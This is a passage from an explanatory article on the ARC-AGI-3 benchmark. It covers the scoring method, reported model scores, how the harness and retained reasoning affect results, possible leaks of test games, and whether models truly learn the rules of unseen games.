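where *h* is the human baseline and *a* the agent's number of actions. Uncompleted levels score 0. The score for a game weights the levels by their number, so the fifth counts five times as much as the first, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

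An agent that finishes every level in twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. If it finishes only the first three of five levels at that rate, it scores

$$\frac{(1+2+3)\times 0.25}{15}=10\%.$$

An agent can therefore learn a good deal and still get a low score. A score of 63%, for example, could mean that the agent finished everything with 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched people on some games and failed at others.

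When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. The best models now score close to 100%, though scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal.

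| Model | Highest reported score | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Other recent models score far lower, with Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%, so only the strongest models have this ability.

### What the harness reveals about context

The gap between the two columns is informative because each model has the same weights in both. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

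The same issue had come up in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and condensed old context, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

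These results, like the context tests for control agents, show that behaviour depends on what the model retains from earlier steps, which rules out pure recall and a fixed policy. But they do not measure learning alone, because a model that loses its reasoning also loses its plan and has to work it out again, even if it already understands the rules.

Astra's notes are more direct evidence of learning. They recorded object positions, what each control did and which steps remained, in a compact notation the model invented for the game. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a navigation program for a maze game, then added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what it saw. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

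Such efficiency could also be a warning sign, since an agent that already knew a game would not need to explore. The foundation estimates the fewest actions that someone who fully understands each game would need. If a model came close to that number on its first attempt, researchers would have to ask whether it had inferred the rules unusually quickly or had encountered them before.

### Could the games have leaked?

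The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking, because every test sends them to a developer's servers. A developer could also train a model on many imitation games without seeing any of the private ones. The foundation tries to discount scores that result from this, but it can't inspect the training data.

Results on the public games are even harder to interpret. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human play. Academics usually have to use these games anyway. *Schema* (2026) uses all 25 because the others are not available for general research. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the model's official score, so the 30% and the 100% may come from different sets of games.

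Designing a harness around known games can also inflate a score. In one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the score was 0% with or without it. The foundation concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough but needed the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance.

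The competition protects better against leaks because entrants submit their agents, which then play hidden games on limited hardware with no internet connection. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry based on an open language model that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This agent tried short sequences of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It did not train any weights on the test games, so whatever it learned about them had to come from its context and those files.

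Frieder's figure is the highest of several submissions, so it may be slightly inflated, and the system was built for this benchmark. Even so, a leak through a developer's servers cannot explain the figure. Together with the leading models' scores, it is strong evidence that language models can work out the rules of an unseen game during a test.

It is harder to say how new those rules are to a model. The designers deliberately built the games from basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, which appear throughout the training text. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, so a model can learn what a control does from one well-chosen action. A model may therefore succeed by recognising familiar parts and learning how a particular game combines them, as people presumably do.
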